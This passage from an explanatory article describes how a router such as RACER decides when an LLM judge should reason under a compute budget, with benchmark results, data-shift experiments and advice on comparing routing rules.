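Cost is the number of tokens relative to the direct judge, so C = 3 allows three times the direct judge's tokens on average. To enforce the budget, training puts a price, λ, on each unit of cost, and raises it when the router overspends. Leaving aside some refinements, the router should then choose reasoning when

p(reasoning is right) − p(direct is right) > λ × (cost of reasoning − 1)

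If λ is 0.02 and reasoning uses six times as much compute as a direct verdict, reasoning must raise the chance of a correct verdict by more than 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. In the 1,000-pair example, it would be worthwhile for the average maths pair, which gains 25 points, but not for the average chat pair.

RACER also prepares for data that differ from its training set. Rather than maximise accuracy on the training pairs as they stand, it considers every reweighting of them within a fixed distance and trains for the worst one. In practice, each batch gets new weights:

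weight for accuracy ∝ exp((average correctness − correctness) / τ)

weight for cost ∝ exp((cost − average cost) / τ)

Correctness is 1 or 0, and a smaller τ makes the weights more uneven. When τ is 1, a wrong verdict counts 2.7 times as much as a right one. If the router's choices lead to right verdicts on 80% of a batch, the other 20% carry about 40% of the weight. The cost weights similarly give more influence to pairs that take more computation to judge.

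The researchers trained the router on 40,000 pairs, half of them about maths and code, and tested it on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. For one test they used the two Llama judges from their side experiment:

| Rule | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.32% | 1.00 |
| RACER, budget of 2 | 79.37% | 2.05 |
| RACER, budget of 3 | 80.87% | 2.89 |
| Random choice, reasoning as often as RACER at a budget of 3 | 76.06% | 3.15 |
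| Always reason | 79.93% | 4.12 |

With a budget of 3, the router was more accurate than either judge alone. It can achieve this because the two judges make different mistakes:

accuracy of the mixture = accuracy of always reasoning + spoiled verdicts avoided − corrections missed

Here the router avoided more wrong verdicts than it missed corrections, and the difference was 0.94% of pairs. If the figure pools all three test sets, that is about 50 pairs out of 5,368. Random choice can't produce such a gain, since its average accuracy falls between those of the two judges. The router also used less compute than random choice while reasoning equally often, so it must have tended to pick pairs with shorter rationales for reasoning.

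The best possible router would be right whenever either judge is. In the 1,000-pair example, its accuracy would be 75% + 13% = 88%. Wu and colleagues calculate similar ceilings for their 8B judge, including 90.3% on JudgeBench, and take them as a sign that better routing could improve accuracy a lot. But part of any such ceiling is due to luck. If two judges guessed independently, at least one would be right 75% of the time, but no router could reach that accuracy because nothing about a pair would predict which guess was right.

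Simpler routers come close to RACER. Averaged over the three test sets with a budget of 4, RACER beat the best of three existing methods by 0.6 to 1.1 points. One of those methods, which follows the results of similar past pairs, scored 84.1% with the 4B judges and used 2.5 times as much compute as direct judging. RACER scored 85.8% and used 3.4 times as much. A team with enough labelled data for a router can reasonably try a simpler one first.

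### Asking the model whether it needs to reason

Letting the judge itself decide when to reason would avoid the need for a separate router. Zhang and colleagues showed each pair to the direct judge and had it answer only "yes" or "no" to whether it needed its reasoning mode. The three Qwen3 models answered "yes" for 99.5% to 99.9% of pairs, so the results were practically the same as when the judge always reasoned.

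The question mentioned no downside to reasoning, which may have made the model less likely to answer "no". An untrained judge's answer about whether it needs to reason is not a usable rule for deciding when it should. The probability of "yes" might have been higher for pairs that benefited from reasoning, in which case a threshold on it could have worked, but the researchers recorded only the answers. Training can also help, as it did with the *AdaGuard* safety model.

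### When the pairs change

A router learns how much reasoning helps and how much compute it takes, and either can change after training. Zhang and colleagues trained a router on safety pairs, where reasoning took 3.4 times as much compute as a direct verdict, and tested it on pairs designed to expose biases, where reasoning took 4.7 times as much. With an average budget of twice the compute of a direct verdict, a router that treated all pairs alike could use reasoning on 42% of the safety pairs, since 1 + 0.42 × 2.4 ≈ 2. Using reasoning on the same share of the new pairs would raise the average to 1 + 0.42 × 3.7 ≈ 2.6. Reweighting for compute kept RACER within its budget in this experiment but lowered its accuracy somewhat.

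A second router was trained on pairs for which reasoning cost 11.2 times as much. It had budget to spare on the new pairs, and reweighting for accuracy worked best there. The developer therefore has to guess which way the data will shift before choosing the weights. The researchers turned off the cost reweighting in the main benchmark tests.

Flaws in the training pairs can also mislead a router. The pairs in that second experiment came from Magpie Ultra, which Chen and colleagues excluded from their own training data after finding that its rejected responses consistently contained a stray formatting marker that the accepted ones lacked. If a direct judge can pick the winner from such a marker, the router learns to skip reasoning on pairs where reasoning might otherwise have helped.

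### Comparing rules on the same pairs

A team that has already run both modes on its labelled pairs can test any of these rules without running the judge again. For each pair, it looks up the verdict of the mode that the rule would have chosen. These invented results extend the 1,000-pair example:

| Rule | Pairs with reasoning | Corrected | Spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 400 | 110 | 10 | 85.0% |
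| Unsure pairs of any type | 500 | 118 | 42 | 82.6% |
| Unsure maths pairs only | 250 | 104 | 9 | 84.5% |

Choosing by confidence alone does worse than choosing by task, because it sends most of the chat pairs that reasoning spoils to reasoning. Using confidence to choose only among maths pairs works better. Compared with reasoning on every maths pair, this combined rule writes 150 fewer rationales, misses six corrections and avoids one spoiled verdict. If the two rules were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur one time in eight, so the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

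The team should set thresholds and task categories on one half of its labelled pairs and compare rules on the other half, since a rule with many adjustable parts will fit the first half partly by luck. A few hundred pairs are enough for about two or three broad task types, with a fixed rule for them. After launch, the team can run the judge with and without reasoning on a small random sample of real pairs and have people label those where the verdicts differ. If reasoning starts to spoil more verdicts than it corrects in some category, the rule for that category needs to change.
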